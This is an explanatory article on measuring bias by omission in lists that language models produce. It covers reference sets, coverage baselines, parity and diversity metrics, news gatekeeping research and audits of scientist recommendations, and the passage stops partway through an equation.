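# Measuring Bias by Omission When Language Models List Examples

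## What bias by omission in a list means and why it is hard to measure

People often ask language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to list things such as political scandals, massacres, or the leading scientists in a field. A list shows bias by omission when its selection favors one side, even if every item is true. Fact-checking cannot detect this bias because an omission is not a false statement. To measure it, evaluators first need some idea of what the list could have included and what it should have included.

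In an invented country, 60 ministers have resigned over corruption, 36 from party A and 24 from party B. A user asks a model for ten names and gets five from each party. Supporters of party B may call the list biased, because their party accounts for 40 percent of the resignations but half of the names. Someone else may call the same list balanced. Checking the names again will not settle the disagreement, because all ten ministers did resign over corruption.

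### The terms, applied to the example

The user's question is an enumeration prompt, which is a request for a model to list several cases of one kind, with or without a stated number. The reference set is the evaluator's list of cases that qualify for inclusion, here all 60 ministers. Recall is the share of the reference set that the answer contains. The example answer names ten of the 60 ministers, so its recall is about 17 percent. That is the maximum for a ten-name answer, so low recall means little by itself when the user wanted a short list. Recall within each party is more informative. It is 14 percent for party A (5 of 36) and 21 percent for party B (5 of 24).

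Models' answers vary between runs, so a careful evaluator asks the same question many times. A minister's inclusion rate is the share of those answers that name the minister. A minister named in 80 of 100 answers has an inclusion rate of 0.8. The average inclusion rate over the whole reference set equals the average recall. If every answer contains ten correct names, that average must be one in six, and the interesting result is how unevenly the individual rates are spread around it.

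The coverage baseline is the share of a list, or the chance of inclusion, that each kind of case would have if the selection were unbiased. Somebody has to choose this baseline. An unbiased list would have six names from A and four from B if the baseline is each party's share of resignations, but five from each if the baseline is equal representation.

Bias by omission is a systematic tendency to leave out some kinds of qualifying case more than a stated baseline justifies. The tendency has to be systematic because chance alone produces lopsided lists. For example, ten names drawn at random from all 60 would split five and five about one time in five. Evaluators also need to state the baseline, because without one there is no way to define how much omission is too much.

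### What the term leaves out

Fabrication is a separate failure, in which the model adds a minister who never resigned. Evaluators measure it with precision, the share of the output that is correct. A model can have low precision, low recall or both, and removing its errors does not raise its recall. *Beyond Questions* (2026) reports an experiment on 600 entities from the database Wikidata, split into three groups by how well known they are. In each group, about half of the output from Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, was correct (precision of 0.51 to 0.54), but the model missed more than nine-tenths of what it could have given (recall of 0.06 to 0.08).

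Omissions from a list are harder to notice than a refusal. If the model declines to name any ministers, the user knows that the list is missing, but a user who gets ten good names has no way to tell from the answer that 50 others exist.

Bias by omission in a list is unrelated to what psychologists call "omission bias", the tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from failing to act. *OMIT the Action* (2026) measures that tendency in language models, using moral dilemmas rather than lists.

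Cherry-picking is closer to bias by omission in a list. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) includes a guide for spotting political slant in a model's answers, which defines cherry-picking as presenting only the facts that support a narrative while omitting "readily available contradictory information". This definition doesn't fully fit a list of ten surnames, because the list has no narrative. "Readily available" is even harder to apply, because a grader (a person or model that scores answers against written criteria) who sees only the answer has to remember without help which other ministers there were.

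### The editor who kept what he rejected

News researchers encountered this problem decades earlier. They use the term "gatekeeping" for choosing a few items to publish from the many available. The term comes from the social psychologist Kurt Lewin, who used "gatekeeper" for whoever decides what passes a given point in a channel. In *The "Gatekeeper"* (1964), a reprint of a 1950 article, White studied the wire editor of a morning newspaper with a circulation of about 30,000 in an industrial city in the American Midwest. The editor, whom White called Mr. Gates, filled the front page and its continuation pages with national and international stories from three news agencies.

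For the week of February 6 to 13, 1949, Mr. Gates put rejected copy into a large box by his desk instead of the wastebasket. At one o'clock, after finishing his pages, he went back through the box and wrote on each piece why he had rejected it, if he could remember. This took him an hour and a half to two hours every night. White could then compare the copy the agencies sent with the copy the newspaper printed. The agencies sent roughly 12,000 column inches (White's text has 12,400, and the categories in his table add up to 11,910), and the newspaper printed 1,297.

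| Category of news | Column inches received | Column inches used | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human interest | 4,171 | 301 | 7% |
| Crime | 527 | 41 | 8% |
| National politics | 1,722 | 205 | 12% |
| Farming | 301 | 78 | 26% |
| Science | 205 | 63 | 31% |
| All categories, including those not shown | 11,910 | 1,297 | 11% |

The last column, calculated from White's figures, is roughly an inclusion rate for each category. Mr. Gates used a smaller share of the human interest material he received than of any other category. Human interest still took up the most printed space, so a reader of the newspaper would have guessed that he favoured it. The low rate does not necessarily show a prejudice against the subject, because three agencies were sending overlapping accounts of the same events and he may have been rejecting duplicates. That week they sent a great many accounts of the trial of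 Cardinal Mindszenty in Hungary, most of which White classified as human interest.

White took Mr. Gates's notes on the rejected copy as proof of how subjective news selection is. Mr. Gates had marked 18 pieces "B.S." and 16 "propaganda", and had dismissed one with "he's too Red". But the table of reasons also suggests that many pieces were rejected for lack of space, which accounts for 640 of its 1,333 entries.

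Later scholars doubted that the editor had as much power as White supposed. Reese and Ballinger (2001), in *The Roots of a Sociology of News*, point out that Mr. Gates could choose only from what the agencies sent, which reporters and other editors had already filtered. His mix of categories also resembled the agencies'. Whitney and Becker (1982), in *'Keeping the Gates' for Gatekeepers*, cite a rank correlation of 0.64 between the categories on the wire and those he picked, and one of 0.80 from a repeat study of him 17 years later.

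That resemblance could mean that editors copy the agencies' proportions or that both have the same taste in news. Whitney and Becker tested these explanations in an experiment on 46 newspaper and television editors in Ohio. Each editor chose 21 stories from each of two packs of 98. One pack held 14 stories in each of seven categories. The other imitated the uneven supply that Mr. Gates had received, from 5 labour stories up to 24 international ones. With the uneven pack, the editors mostly followed the supply. Labour made up 5.1 percent of the pack and 5.3 percent of their choices, though they took far less international news than the pack offered. Editors following their own taste should have picked a similar mix from the even pack, but these editors did not. Seven categories are few for a correlation, but the experiment gives a good reason to check where a slant entered before attributing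 it to the last person who handled the copy.

### Three kinds of bias, and a reassuring result

By the end of the century there were enough studies of election news to pool. D'Alessio and Allen (2000), in *Media bias in presidential elections*, combined 59 quantitative studies of American campaigns since 1948 and sorted partisan bias into three types. Gatekeeping bias is a preference for selecting stories from one party. Coverage bias concerns how much coverage each party gets, and statement bias how favourable that coverage is. Applied to the resignations, gatekeeping bias would affect which ministers the model names, coverage bias how many lines it spends on each, and statement bias how harshly it describes them. Bias by omission in a list belongs with gatekeeping. (The word "coverage" in "coverage baseline" has nothing to do with the number of lines.)

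D'Alessio and Allen found no significant bias in newspapers and virtually none in news magazines. Television network news showed small coverage and statement biases, which they judged "probably insubstantial". In *Media Bias in Presidential Election Coverage 1948-2008* (2012), D'Alessio returned to the question with 99 studies and argued that accusations of bias generally rest on instances that the accuser has picked out. A screenshot of one chatbot answer that omits one scandal is also a picked instance.

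How reassuring the result is depends on the baseline used. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, observes that studies of Republicans and Democrats are relatively easy to run because balanced coverage of the two sides is an obvious standard. There is no such standard for selecting issues and events. A list of corrupt ministers, massacres or scientists, for example, doesn't have two sides that should get equal coverage.

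### The unobserved population

Most researchers have only the published news, without a box of rejected stories like Mr. Gates's. *Is Network News Coverage of the President Biased?* (Groeling and Kernell, 1998) explains why that is not enough. In a long-running count of evaluations of the president on the evening news, favourable ones outnumbered unfavourable ones in only 3 of the 24 quarters covering the first three years of George Bush's presidency and the first three of Bill Clinton's. The networks may have preferred bad news, or the presidents may have been doing badly. The published stories fit either explanation, because the stories that would distinguish between them were never broadcast. Cases like these, which could have been selected but were not and which the published output does not reveal, are the unobserved population.

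Groeling and Kernell avoided the problem by narrowing the question. The television networks ran their own polls on the president's approval rating and archived the results publicly, so for this one kind of story a researcher can list everything that was available to report. For 1990 to 1995, they found qualified support for a bias towards bad news, stronger evidence that changes in approval in either direction drove the reporting, and no significant difference between a Republican and a Democratic president. They also cautioned that the archive itself could be slanted, because networks decide when to commission polls and might poll more often when they expect approval to drop.

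Groeling later repeated the exercise for 1997 to 2008, adding Fox News, and this time found partisan differences. According to Scientific American's *Going beyond Fair and Balanced*, CBS was 35 percent less likely to report a five-point drop in Clinton's approval than a similar rise, and 33 percent more likely to report a drop than a rise for George W. Bush. Fox showed the opposite pattern. The statistical strength of these results varied by network. Press releases also give researchers a complete set to compare with coverage, since the parties publish them whether or not any newspaper picks them up. *Partisan Bias in Message Selection* reports partisan bias in which releases the media covered during a general election campaign, with greater bias for the more newsworthy ones.

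A finding of no bias in published stories is weak evidence about how those stories were selected. The pooled election studies may have missed selection bias because they lacked the rejected items, but the settings of studies with and without those items differ too much to be confident of this.

Omissions are harder to study in a language model than in a newspaper. A model builds its answer one fragment of text at a time. It need not first list 60 ministers and then remove 50, and it leaves no notes on the names it omitted. An evaluator can ask the model afterwards why it left someone out, but the reply is new text and may not describe how the model produced the first answer. Mr. Gates also wrote his notes afterwards, but he had the rejected copy in front of him.

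Repeated sampling reveals some of the examples that a single answer leaves out, but not those that never appear in any answer. For example, a minister who appears in 3 answers out of 100 is one the model can name but usually doesn't.

Another partial substitute is the model's training text, the closest equivalent to a wire service. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) uses OLMo, a project that publishes its whole training corpus, to count how often the text mentions each person or thing. The models' judgments of popularity followed those counts more closely than they followed popularity on Wikipedia. An evaluator of an open model could therefore check whether the training text mentions party B's ministers more often. However, few developers publish their corpora, and a count of mentions does not show which names were candidates for a particular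 answer. For most purposes, the evaluator has to compile a reference set by hand.

### Why summaries are easier

Summaries also leave things out, and there the evaluator starts with an advantage: the source text fixes what the summary could have included. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, built a detector for omissions in the summaries that language models write of hospital stays. It treats the patient's notes as a set of sentences S. A model trained on older summaries by clinicians estimates, for each sentence, the chance that a clinician would have included its content. The detector keeps the K sentences with the highest estimates (K was 100 in their tests) and flags those that the new summary does not cover. The candidate omissions are therefore

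TopK(S) ∩ {s in S : coverage of s = 0}.

Two clinicians reviewed the ten top-ranked candidates for each of 25 hospital stays. On average, 5.6 of the ten candidates per stay were confirmed as clinically meaningful by at least one clinician.

Importance is still a matter of judgment in this method, based on past clinicians' habits, but S is known. For an enumeration prompt, S is every qualifying case in the world, and no document contains them all until someone compiles one. An evaluator of the ministers' list has to find the 60 resignations before judging which of them mattered.

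That extra work may explain a gap in the research. In a February 2026 blog post, *Dont ignore omissions!*, Reiter describes a quick search of papers from two large conferences on language processing. At ACL 2025, 96 papers mentioned hallucination, the field's usual word for fabrication, and none mentioned omission. At EMNLP 2025, the counts were 64 and 1. In an archive of the field's papers from early 2024, the ratio was about 5 to 1, so the imbalance seems to have grown. This crude keyword search would miss papers that discuss omission as recall or completeness, but the difference is still large. It also does not reflect how often the two errors occur, at least in medicine. Lin and colleagues cite a review of 147 machine-written chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations.

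Reiter suspects that researchers prefer to study hallucinations because they know how to check for them. An evaluator can find hallucinations by splitting the text into claims and testing each one. Finding omissions requires a list of what the text should have included, and making that list takes knowledge of the subject and of what the user needs.

### Four standards of comparison

Even with a perfect list of all 60 ministers, there are four competing views of what "should have been there" means when there is room for only ten.

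Whether a list of "ten ministers who resigned over corruption" is biased depends on the standard used. One standard is that each party's share of the names should match its share of the resignations. Another is that the gravest or most consequential resignations should come first, whatever the party, though this standard has to account for agenda-setting, the influence of media coverage on which issues people think important. A third is that comparable cases should have the same chance of inclusion, so two ministers who did much the same thing and differ only in party should appear equally often. A fourth is that the list should match what the person asking would reasonably expect.

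## The view that a list should mirror the population of cases

On this view, the coverage baseline is each group's share of all qualifying cases. A list drawn from the 60 ministers who resigned over corruption should include six from party A for every four from party B.

This baseline is attractive mainly because it doesn't depend on the model's list, news coverage or how famous each case is. An evaluator can count resignations in an official register before seeing any answer from the model. Two evaluators with opposite politics should get the same count, provided they agree on what qualifies. If newspapers had for years given party B's scandals more space, a baseline built from press coverage would contain that slant, but the register would still show 36 and 24.

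A second argument concerns groups that rarely appear anywhere. In 1976 the communication researchers George Gerbner and Larry Gross argued that appearing in fiction signals that a group exists socially, and they called absence from television drama "symbolic annihilation." The sociologist Gaye Tuchman applied the phrase to women in the American mass media in 1978. A student who asks for leading physicists and gets only men may conclude that physics has no women worth naming, even though nothing in the list is false.

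Researchers on language technology now call this kind of harm erasure. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) defines it through six things an evaluator has to specify. In the physics example, the target is women and the object of analysis is the list. The base knowledge is whatever the list ought to reflect, here the physicists it could have drawn on. The background conditions are patterns the evaluator thinks it wrong to reproduce, such as a history of overlooking women's work. The alternative is a different list that reproduces those patterns less, and the de-emphasis is how far the actual list falls short of that alternative.

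The base knowledge is close to what a reference set supplies, and the alternative serves as a coverage baseline. But Liu and colleagues leave the choice of alternative to the evaluator, so concern about erasure does not necessarily call for proportional lists. If a group makes up 3 percent of a large population, its proportional share of a ten-name list is 0.3 of a name, and ten names drawn at random would omit it about 74 percent of the time. Someone who mainly wants to prevent erasure might guarantee the group a place, which would over-represent it. The two concerns conflict less over many answers. If the group never appears in 200 lists, the lists are neither proportional nor inclusive.

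### Four ways to score a list

Four measures turn the comparison into numbers. Let p be a group's share of the list and q its share of the reference set.

The representation ratio is the simplest:

R = p / q

A value of 1 means the group has its proportional share. In the list of five ministers from each party, party A's ratio is 0.5 / 0.6, or 0.83, and party B's is 0.5 / 0.4, or 1.25.

Total variation distance combines all the groups into one number:

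TV = ½ × the sum over groups of |p − q|

This is the fraction of the list that would have to change groups for the shares to match. For the ministers it is 0.1, because swapping one name out of ten would give six and four. Parity, the closeness between the make-up of a list and the make-up of a reference population, is then

Parity = 1 − TV

which makes 0.9 for the ministers.

Diversity ignores the reference set and measures how evenly the list is spread over the groups. The usual formula is normalised entropy:

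Diversity = −(the sum over groups of p × ln p) / ln G

where G is the number of groups and a group with no names adds nothing to the sum. The result is 0 if every name comes from one group and 1 if all groups have equal shares.

Diversity and parity can differ sharply when the population is lopsided. Suppose 90 percent of the physicists in a country are men, and three models each list ten physicists.

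| List | Women's representation ratio | Parity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 men, no women | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 9 men, 1 woman | 1 | 1.0 | 0.47 |
| 5 men, 5 women | 5 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The list with nine men has perfect parity but mediocre diversity, while the evenly split list has the best diversity and the worst parity. So an evaluator who reports only that a model's lists became "more representative" hasn't said which of the two measures improved.

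The first row shows a more serious problem for the mirror view. A list with no women still gets a parity of 0.9. Total variation distance counts absolute differences, so leaving out a small group lowers parity only slightly. The omission is obvious from the representation ratio. Anyone who adopts this baseline out of concern about erasure should therefore report each group's ratio alongside parity.

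### An early test with countries

Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023), in *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, chose a ratio for this reason. They studied ten older models, the largest of which was GPT-NeoX. They calculated the probability each model assigned to sentences such as "I live in Canada" for 127 countries, rather than asking for lists, and rescaled the results to add up to one. Their baseline was each country's share of the world's English speakers, since the models had been trained on English text.

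They counted a country as erased if its share of English speakers was more than three times the probability the model gave it, which is a representation ratio below one third. To measure how severe the erasure was overall, they added up

q × ln(q / p)

over the erased countries. The logarithm makes the measure sensitive to relative errors, so small countries count, and the weight q gives more importance to errors that affect many people.

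GPT-2 assigned "I live in Canada" nine times the probability of "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers. Across the ten models, 105 of the 127 countries never fell below the threshold. Five countries fell below it in every model: Nigeria, Pakistan, Eswatini, Uganda and Madagascar. Some erasure occurred under all 955 wordings of the prompt, and larger models did little better than smaller ones. The probabilities closely followed how often each country's name appeared in the training text. Further training designed to correct the imbalance reduced it but slightly lowered the quality of the text.

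The threshold of three has no moral significance. Schwöbel and colleagues chose it using a mathematical rule of thumb, and mention that an American guideline on hiring discrimination would suggest 1.25 instead. The method also tends to give lower probabilities to names that the model splits into several fragments, such as "Uganda", so part of a country's deficit may come from how the model splits its name. One advantage over counting names in answers is that the method assigns a number to every country in the reference set, including those that would never appear in a sampled list.

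### The "Whose Name Comes Up?" audits

The most thorough tests of actual lists come from a series of three papers about recommending scientists. In the first, *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) asked six open models for physicists three times a day for a month. The requests included the "most influential" experts, experts in a subfield, people active in a given decade, and early-career or senior researchers. They also asked for the "statistical twin" of a named person, meaning a physicist with a similar academic profile. The reference population was everyone in the publication records of the American Physical Society (APS), which go back to 1893.

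All six models named too few people with Asian names, the largest group in the records, and too many with White names. Scientists based in the United States made up 30 percent of the population but more than half of the recommendations in every task, a representation ratio above 1.6. The results for gender were closer to the baseline. Men were over-represented and women were slightly over-represented, which is possible because the population also includes gender-neutral names and names that the software could not classify, and these were rarer in the lists. When asked for only five top experts, four of the six models named only men.

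The models did respond to the make-up of a field. Women are 32 percent of APS authors in physics education research and 14 percent in condensed matter physics, and four of the six models listed a higher share of women for physics education. In the twins task, some models supplied a physicist when prompted for one resembling Kamala Harris, and Llama 3.1 70B returned women of color in influential positions. Only Gemma 2 produced a refusal, along with a question about what "twin" meant.

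#### Twenty-two models and three attempts to change the result

In the second paper, *Whose Name Comes Up?* (2026), Espín-Noboa and Méndez extended the test to 22 models and added steps a user might take to get better lists. They sent each request twice a day for 31 days, from December 19, 2025 to January 18, 2026, and retried up to twice when an answer was unusable. They checked the names against the APS records and scored the results on nine metrics.

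| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Refusals | Share of attempts in which the model explicitly declined |
| Validity | Share of requests that eventually produced a usable list |
| Duplicates | Repeated names within a list |
| Consistency | Names shared by two consecutive answers, divided by all the names in either |
| Factuality | Share of the distinct names that match a real author in the records |
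| Connectedness | How far the listed authors belong to one network of co-authors |
| Similarity | Average resemblance between the career profiles of each pair of authors |
| Diversity | Normalised entropy of the list's groups |
| Parity | One minus the total variation distance from the APS population |

They calculated diversity and parity separately for perceived gender, perceived ethnicity, number of publications and number of citations.

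DeepSeek's models and Google's Gemini models were the most factual, with about 90 percent of the names they listed matching real authors. DeepSeek's models also had the highest gender and ethnic parity, while Meta's Llama models had the lowest parity on average. Larger models repeated fewer names, but their lists were no closer to the population, and smaller models had slightly higher parity.

In their first intervention, Espín-Noboa and Méndez tried seven values from 0 to 2 for the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into an answer. Higher temperatures generally made answers less usable, less consistent and less factual, while diversity and parity hardly changed. Extra randomness brings up names that a single answer would have left out, but in this test the new names had much the same mix as the old ones. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that sampling more widely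 will average out a slant.

The second intervention was to ask for a particular mix in lists of 100 experts. Some prompts asked for equal numbers of men and women, others for only women, only men or only gender-neutral names. Similar prompts covered ethnicity and high or low citation counts, and another asked for a diverse list. Asking for equal gender representation raised gender diversity, lowered factuality and left gender parity nearly unchanged. Diversity can rise without changing parity because parity depends on how far a list is from the population's share of women, whether above or below it. If women are 20 percent of the population, lists with 5 percent and 35 percent women both have a parity of 0.85.

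Asking only for women necessarily reduced parity, because the population is mostly male. It also reduced factuality, which stayed high when the prompt asked only for men and was lowest for lists restricted to women, Black scientists or scientists with few citations. These prompts changed the list, but more of the names matched no one in the records.

The third intervention, web search, was available for only two Gemini models. It kept factuality high and sometimes raised it slightly, but gender and ethnic diversity fell. The paper's summary also reports lower parity, but in its task-by-task results parity was mostly stable, with modest declines when the models looked for twins of real scientists.

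Espín-Noboa and Méndez conclude that no intervention improved factuality and parity together, and that the tension appears to be structural within their setting. The first conclusion is well supported, since the pattern holds across many models. The experiment can't establish the second, because none of the prompts asked for a list in proportion to the APS population, which is what parity measures. The prompts asked for equal numbers or for one group only, and a model that followed either instruction perfectly would still lose parity in a population where the groups differ in size.

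#### Six disciplines and the effect of list length

Physics may be unusual, and in the third paper, *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) widened the comparison to biology, computer science, mathematics, physics, psychology and sociology. They gave 2,160 prompts to each of 43 models ten times, 928,800 queries in all, and got usable answers to 86 percent of them. Each prompt gave the model a role, such as a doctoral student in Ecuador looking for an advisor, and asked for one, five or ten professors. The reference population had about 6.7 million researchers. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may not apply to current models, but the lessons about measurement do.

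The choice of model explained little of the variation in parity. The number of names requested explained far more, accounting for 16 percent of the variation in gender parity and 43 percent of the variation in parity by number of publications. Requesting ten names instead of one raised gender parity by about 0.20. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that this rise does not mean the longer lists were fairer, because a single scientist belongs to one group and cannot reproduce the proportions of a population.

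For the 60 ministers, unbiased random draws have an average parity of 0.52 for a list of one, 0.84 for a list of five and 0.89 for a list of ten. The list with five names from each party scored 0.9, about the average for a random list of ten. Parity scores therefore need to be compared with those of random lists of the same length, and models need to be compared on lists of equal length.

Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues found that seven models did well on both accuracy and parity, yet reached only 2.2 to 2.4 out of a possible 4 when they added up parity for gender, ethnicity, publications and citations. They describe this as well short of full representativeness. But a third of the prompts asked for a single name, and the researchers had divided the population into thirds by publications and by citations. Any single name can score at most about one third on each of those two attributes, so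 no model could have come near 4.

The share of scientists who worked in the requested field fell by about 42 percentage points when the list had ten names instead of one. The lists were least varied in ethnicity and geography when the prompt placed the user in Japan, while the language of the prompt made little difference. An evaluator who tests a model with one list length and one location could easily mistake the effect of the prompt for a property of the model.

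### Guessing gender and ethnicity from names

Unlike a minister's party, a physicist's gender and ethnicity are usually not on public record, so all three audits inferred them from names. Espín-Noboa and Méndez defend this by arguing that perceived identity often affects visibility more directly than true identity, which is frequently unknown. That argument is reasonable for studying what readers see, but it is weaker support for claims about how many women or Black scientists a list contains.

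Gender is easier to label than ethnicity. Espín-Noboa and Méndez cite F1 scores of 0.95 for their gender software and 0.84 for ethnicity, where F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. But many names get no gender label. In the six-discipline population, women are 26.3 percent of all researchers but 32.5 percent of those with a gender label. In biology the two figures are 30.5 and 40.0 percent. The baseline can shift by almost ten percentage points depending on how the evaluator treats unlabelled names, which is more than many of the differences an audit might be designed to detect.

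Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues had two people label the ethnicity of the same 100 researchers from their names alone. The two labelers agreed on 64. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.49. In 14 of the 36 disagreements, one person chose White and the other chose Black or African American. The software was trained mainly on American data, including Florida's voter register, and methods of this type tend to undercount Black authors and overcount White ones.

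Random labelling errors make a disparity look smaller. Suppose women are 30 percent of a population and 10 percent of a model's lists, and the software mislabels one name in five for each gender. The evaluator will measure 38 percent women in the population and 26 percent in the lists, so a true gap of 20 points looks like 12. Errors that are more common among obscure names than famous ones can instead create a false disparity, because the population contains many more obscure names than the lists do. For this reason, the finding about Asian names in the physics audits deserves some caution, although the overrepresentation of scientists based in the United States doesn't depend on guessing from names.

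### Does "leading" ask for a random sample?

Critics of the mirror view can accept all the measurements and still reject the baseline. Someone who asks for the "most influential" physicists is asking the model to select. Barolo and colleagues used that phrase in their prompts, as did Espín-Noboa and Méndez, and both teams compared the answers with everyone who had ever published in an APS journal. Even a correct answer might differ from that population.

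The objection is decisive against some of the scores. Espín-Noboa and Méndez split the APS authors into four levels by number of publications, with half of all authors in the lowest level and 5 percent in the highest. A list of the top 100 experts with perfect parity would contain about 50 people from the lowest level and five from the highest, which no user wants. Yet their overall social score gives parity for publications and citations the same weight as parity for gender and ethnicity, as does the score used by Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues, so a model can gain points by naming obscure physicists when the user asked for influential ones.

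Defenders of this view have a better reply for gender, ethnicity and country. The user asked the model to select physicists by influence and didn't mention gender. If the model selected by influence alone, women's share of the list should match their share of influential physicists. The remedy is to require that the list mirror only the population of people who meet the criterion in the prompt.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 physicists are women, but only 5 of the 50 most influential are. Lists with 10 percent women have a representation ratio of 0.5 against the whole profession and 1.0 against the top 50. The first ratio describes how the profession looks to a reader of the list. The second is better evidence about whether the model added a slant. If the lists almost never include a woman, both ratios fall towards zero and the word "influential" can't explain the result. The headline comparisons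 in the three audits use the wider population, so they show that the lists differ from the profession but not how much of the difference the models added.

Neutrally worded prompts would help answer that question, but they are hard to find. Espín-Noboa and Méndez asked for "leading scientists" even when they requested early-career researchers. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) uses a prompt for "50 real scholars" in a field, without requiring them to be leading, but the prompt then includes a request for one of each scholar's "most famous essays".

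A direct test would be to send the same request with and without "leading" and compare the groups' shares. If the shares barely changed, the word could not have caused the gap. The mirror view is strongest when no such word appears, as in a plain request for ministers who resigned over corruption, or when the user wants a list long enough to hold most of the cases.

If the prompt asks for "leading" physicists, an evaluator who narrows the population has to decide who the 50 most influential are. Prominence already affects which scientists a model can identify. Liu, Elekes and colleagues found in *Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs* that recognition correlated strongly with measures such as citations. If the evaluator also uses citations to choose the 50, the baseline is no longer independent of fame.

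## The view that a list should follow the importance of cases

On this view, an answer that names ten of the 60 ministers who resigned should name those whose cases were most important. One minister may have resigned after stealing 40 million from a hospital fund, and another after accepting free concert tickets. A reader who asks for examples of corruption and is told about the tickets but not the theft has good reason to complain, whichever parties the two ministers belonged to.

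People who ask for a few examples from a large class usually want ones that matter, even when the prompt has no word like "leading" or "worst". A list that mirrors the population may leave those out. Six minor figures from party A and four from party B would match the proportions in the register of resignations, but the reader would learn little from them about corruption in the country.

The coverage baseline therefore comes from a record of importance compiled independently of the model's answers. In a strict version, the only unbiased list of ten is the ten most important cases. If party A was responsible for eight of the ten costliest scandals, a list with eight names from A and two from B is unbiased, although A accounts for only 60 percent of the resignations. A looser version requires only that a minister's chance of inclusion rise with the importance of the case and not depend on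 party. This version is easier to defend because the tenth and eleventh costliest scandals may differ by a trivial sum, and nobody would call it bias to swap them.

### Choosing a record

Several kinds of record could supply the ranking, and each has a weakness.

| Record | Suitable for | How attention or politics can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Massacres, disasters | Governments hide deaths, and nobody counts them well in some wars |
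| Money lost | Corruption, fraud | Only losses that someone investigated have a figure |
| Court findings | Crimes, abuses of office | Prosecutors choose whom to charge |
| Citations | Scientists, papers | Well-known researchers attract more citations |
| Space in reference works | Almost anything | Editors depend on what others have published |
| News coverage | Recent events | Journalists have already selected the cases |

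The first three describe what happened or what a court decided. The others at least partly measure how much attention a case received, which a biased selection distorts.

### How agenda-setting research compares rankings

Researchers on agenda-setting have been comparing rankings of importance for more than fifty years. During the 1968 presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 registered but uncommitted voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what concerned them most, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also measured how much emphasis the newspapers, magazines and television news available there gave to the same issues. In 1972 they reported a correlation between the voters' concerns and the media's emphasis of 0.967 for major news items and 0.979 for minor ones. A correlation of 1 means two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are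 unrelated.

Figures that high are unusual. G. Ray Funkhouser found 0.78 when he compared news magazines with Gallup polls across the 1960s, and McCombs later wrote that the vast majority of such comparisons give 0.5 or more. The Chapel Hill study covered one town and a few issues. It could not show whether the media influenced the voters, the voters influenced the media, or both were responding to the same events. Later researchers interviewed the same people repeatedly to separate these explanations.

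Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, describe how the field expanded from studying the prominence of issues to include the prominence of their attributes. For the ministers, the original question is which of them a model names, and the newer one is which facts it mentions about each.

The theory also rules out polling the public on which scandals were the worst and using the answers as a record of importance. If people judge importance partly by what the media cover, the poll will partly reproduce the newspapers' selection.

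### The same comparison for a model

To apply this method to a model, the evaluator runs the enumeration prompt many times and calculates each case's inclusion rate. Sorting the cases by that rate gives the model's ranking. The evaluator then ranks the same cases by each record of importance and compares the rankings. The table shows this comparison for six of the invented ministers, with ranks in brackets.

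| Minister | Party | Inclusion rate | Money lost | Newspaper articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 0.90 (1) | 12 million (3) | 2,100 (1) |
| 2 | B | 0.75 (2) | 2 million (5) | 1,400 (3) |
| 3 | A | 0.60 (3) | 40 million (1) | 1,600 (2) |
| 4 | B | 0.35 (4) | 0.5 million (6) | 700 (4) |
| 5 | A | 0.10 (5) | 25 million (2) | 90 (6) |
| 6 | A | 0.05 (6) | 8 million (4) | 150 (5) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. With no ties, it is

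ρ = 1 − 6 × (the sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a case's two ranks and n is the number of cases. For money lost, the squared differences add up to 34, so ρ is 1 − 204/210, or 0.03. For newspaper articles they add up to 4, so ρ is 0.89. The model's ranking is close to the newspapers' and has almost nothing to do with the sums stolen.

Six cases are too few for much confidence, so a real audit needs more. Two unrelated rankings of six would reach 0.89 less than 2 percent of the time, but they would reach 0.54 about 15 percent of the time.

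The correlation also doesn't measure partisan bias, since a model might list colourful stories from both parties regardless of the money lost. The evaluator has to check separately whether one party's ministers rank higher than the record justifies. In the example, party B's ministers rank on average 2.3 places higher in the model's answers than they do by money lost, and party A's rank 2.3 places lower. When the comparison is with a ranking by newspaper articles, the gap is only a third of a place in each direction.

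With all 60 ministers, many would probably appear in no answer and would tie at zero. Spearman's method can give tied cases their average rank, but the result then contains little information about the ministers at the bottom. It helps to also report a simpler figure, such as how many of the ten costliest scandals appear in at least half of the answers.

### How news researchers measure selection

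*Fair and Balanced?* (Budak, Goel and Rao, 2016) is one of the largest studies of selection in American news. The researchers collected 803,146 stories that 15 outlets published in 2013, using the browsing records of people who had installed a Microsoft toolbar. They used software to identify about 115,000 of the stories as political news, then paid online workers to classify a sample of 10,502, weighted towards the most-read stories.

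Each worker assigned the story to one or two of 15 topics, then rated separately how favourable it was to Democrats and to Republicans. This separated selection (called "issue filtering" in the study) from framing, which is how an outlet presents the issues it selects.

The outlets were more alike than their reputations suggest. The correlation between the topics covered by the New York Times and Fox News was 0.83. Scandals were the exception. Democratic scandals made up 4 percent of political articles in the Times and almost 10 percent on Fox, while Republican scandals made up 4 percent in the Times and 1.5 percent on Fox.

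To test the pattern across all the outlets, Budak and colleagues fitted an equation for each topic:

log(C / (1 − C)) = β₀ + β₁ × I + error

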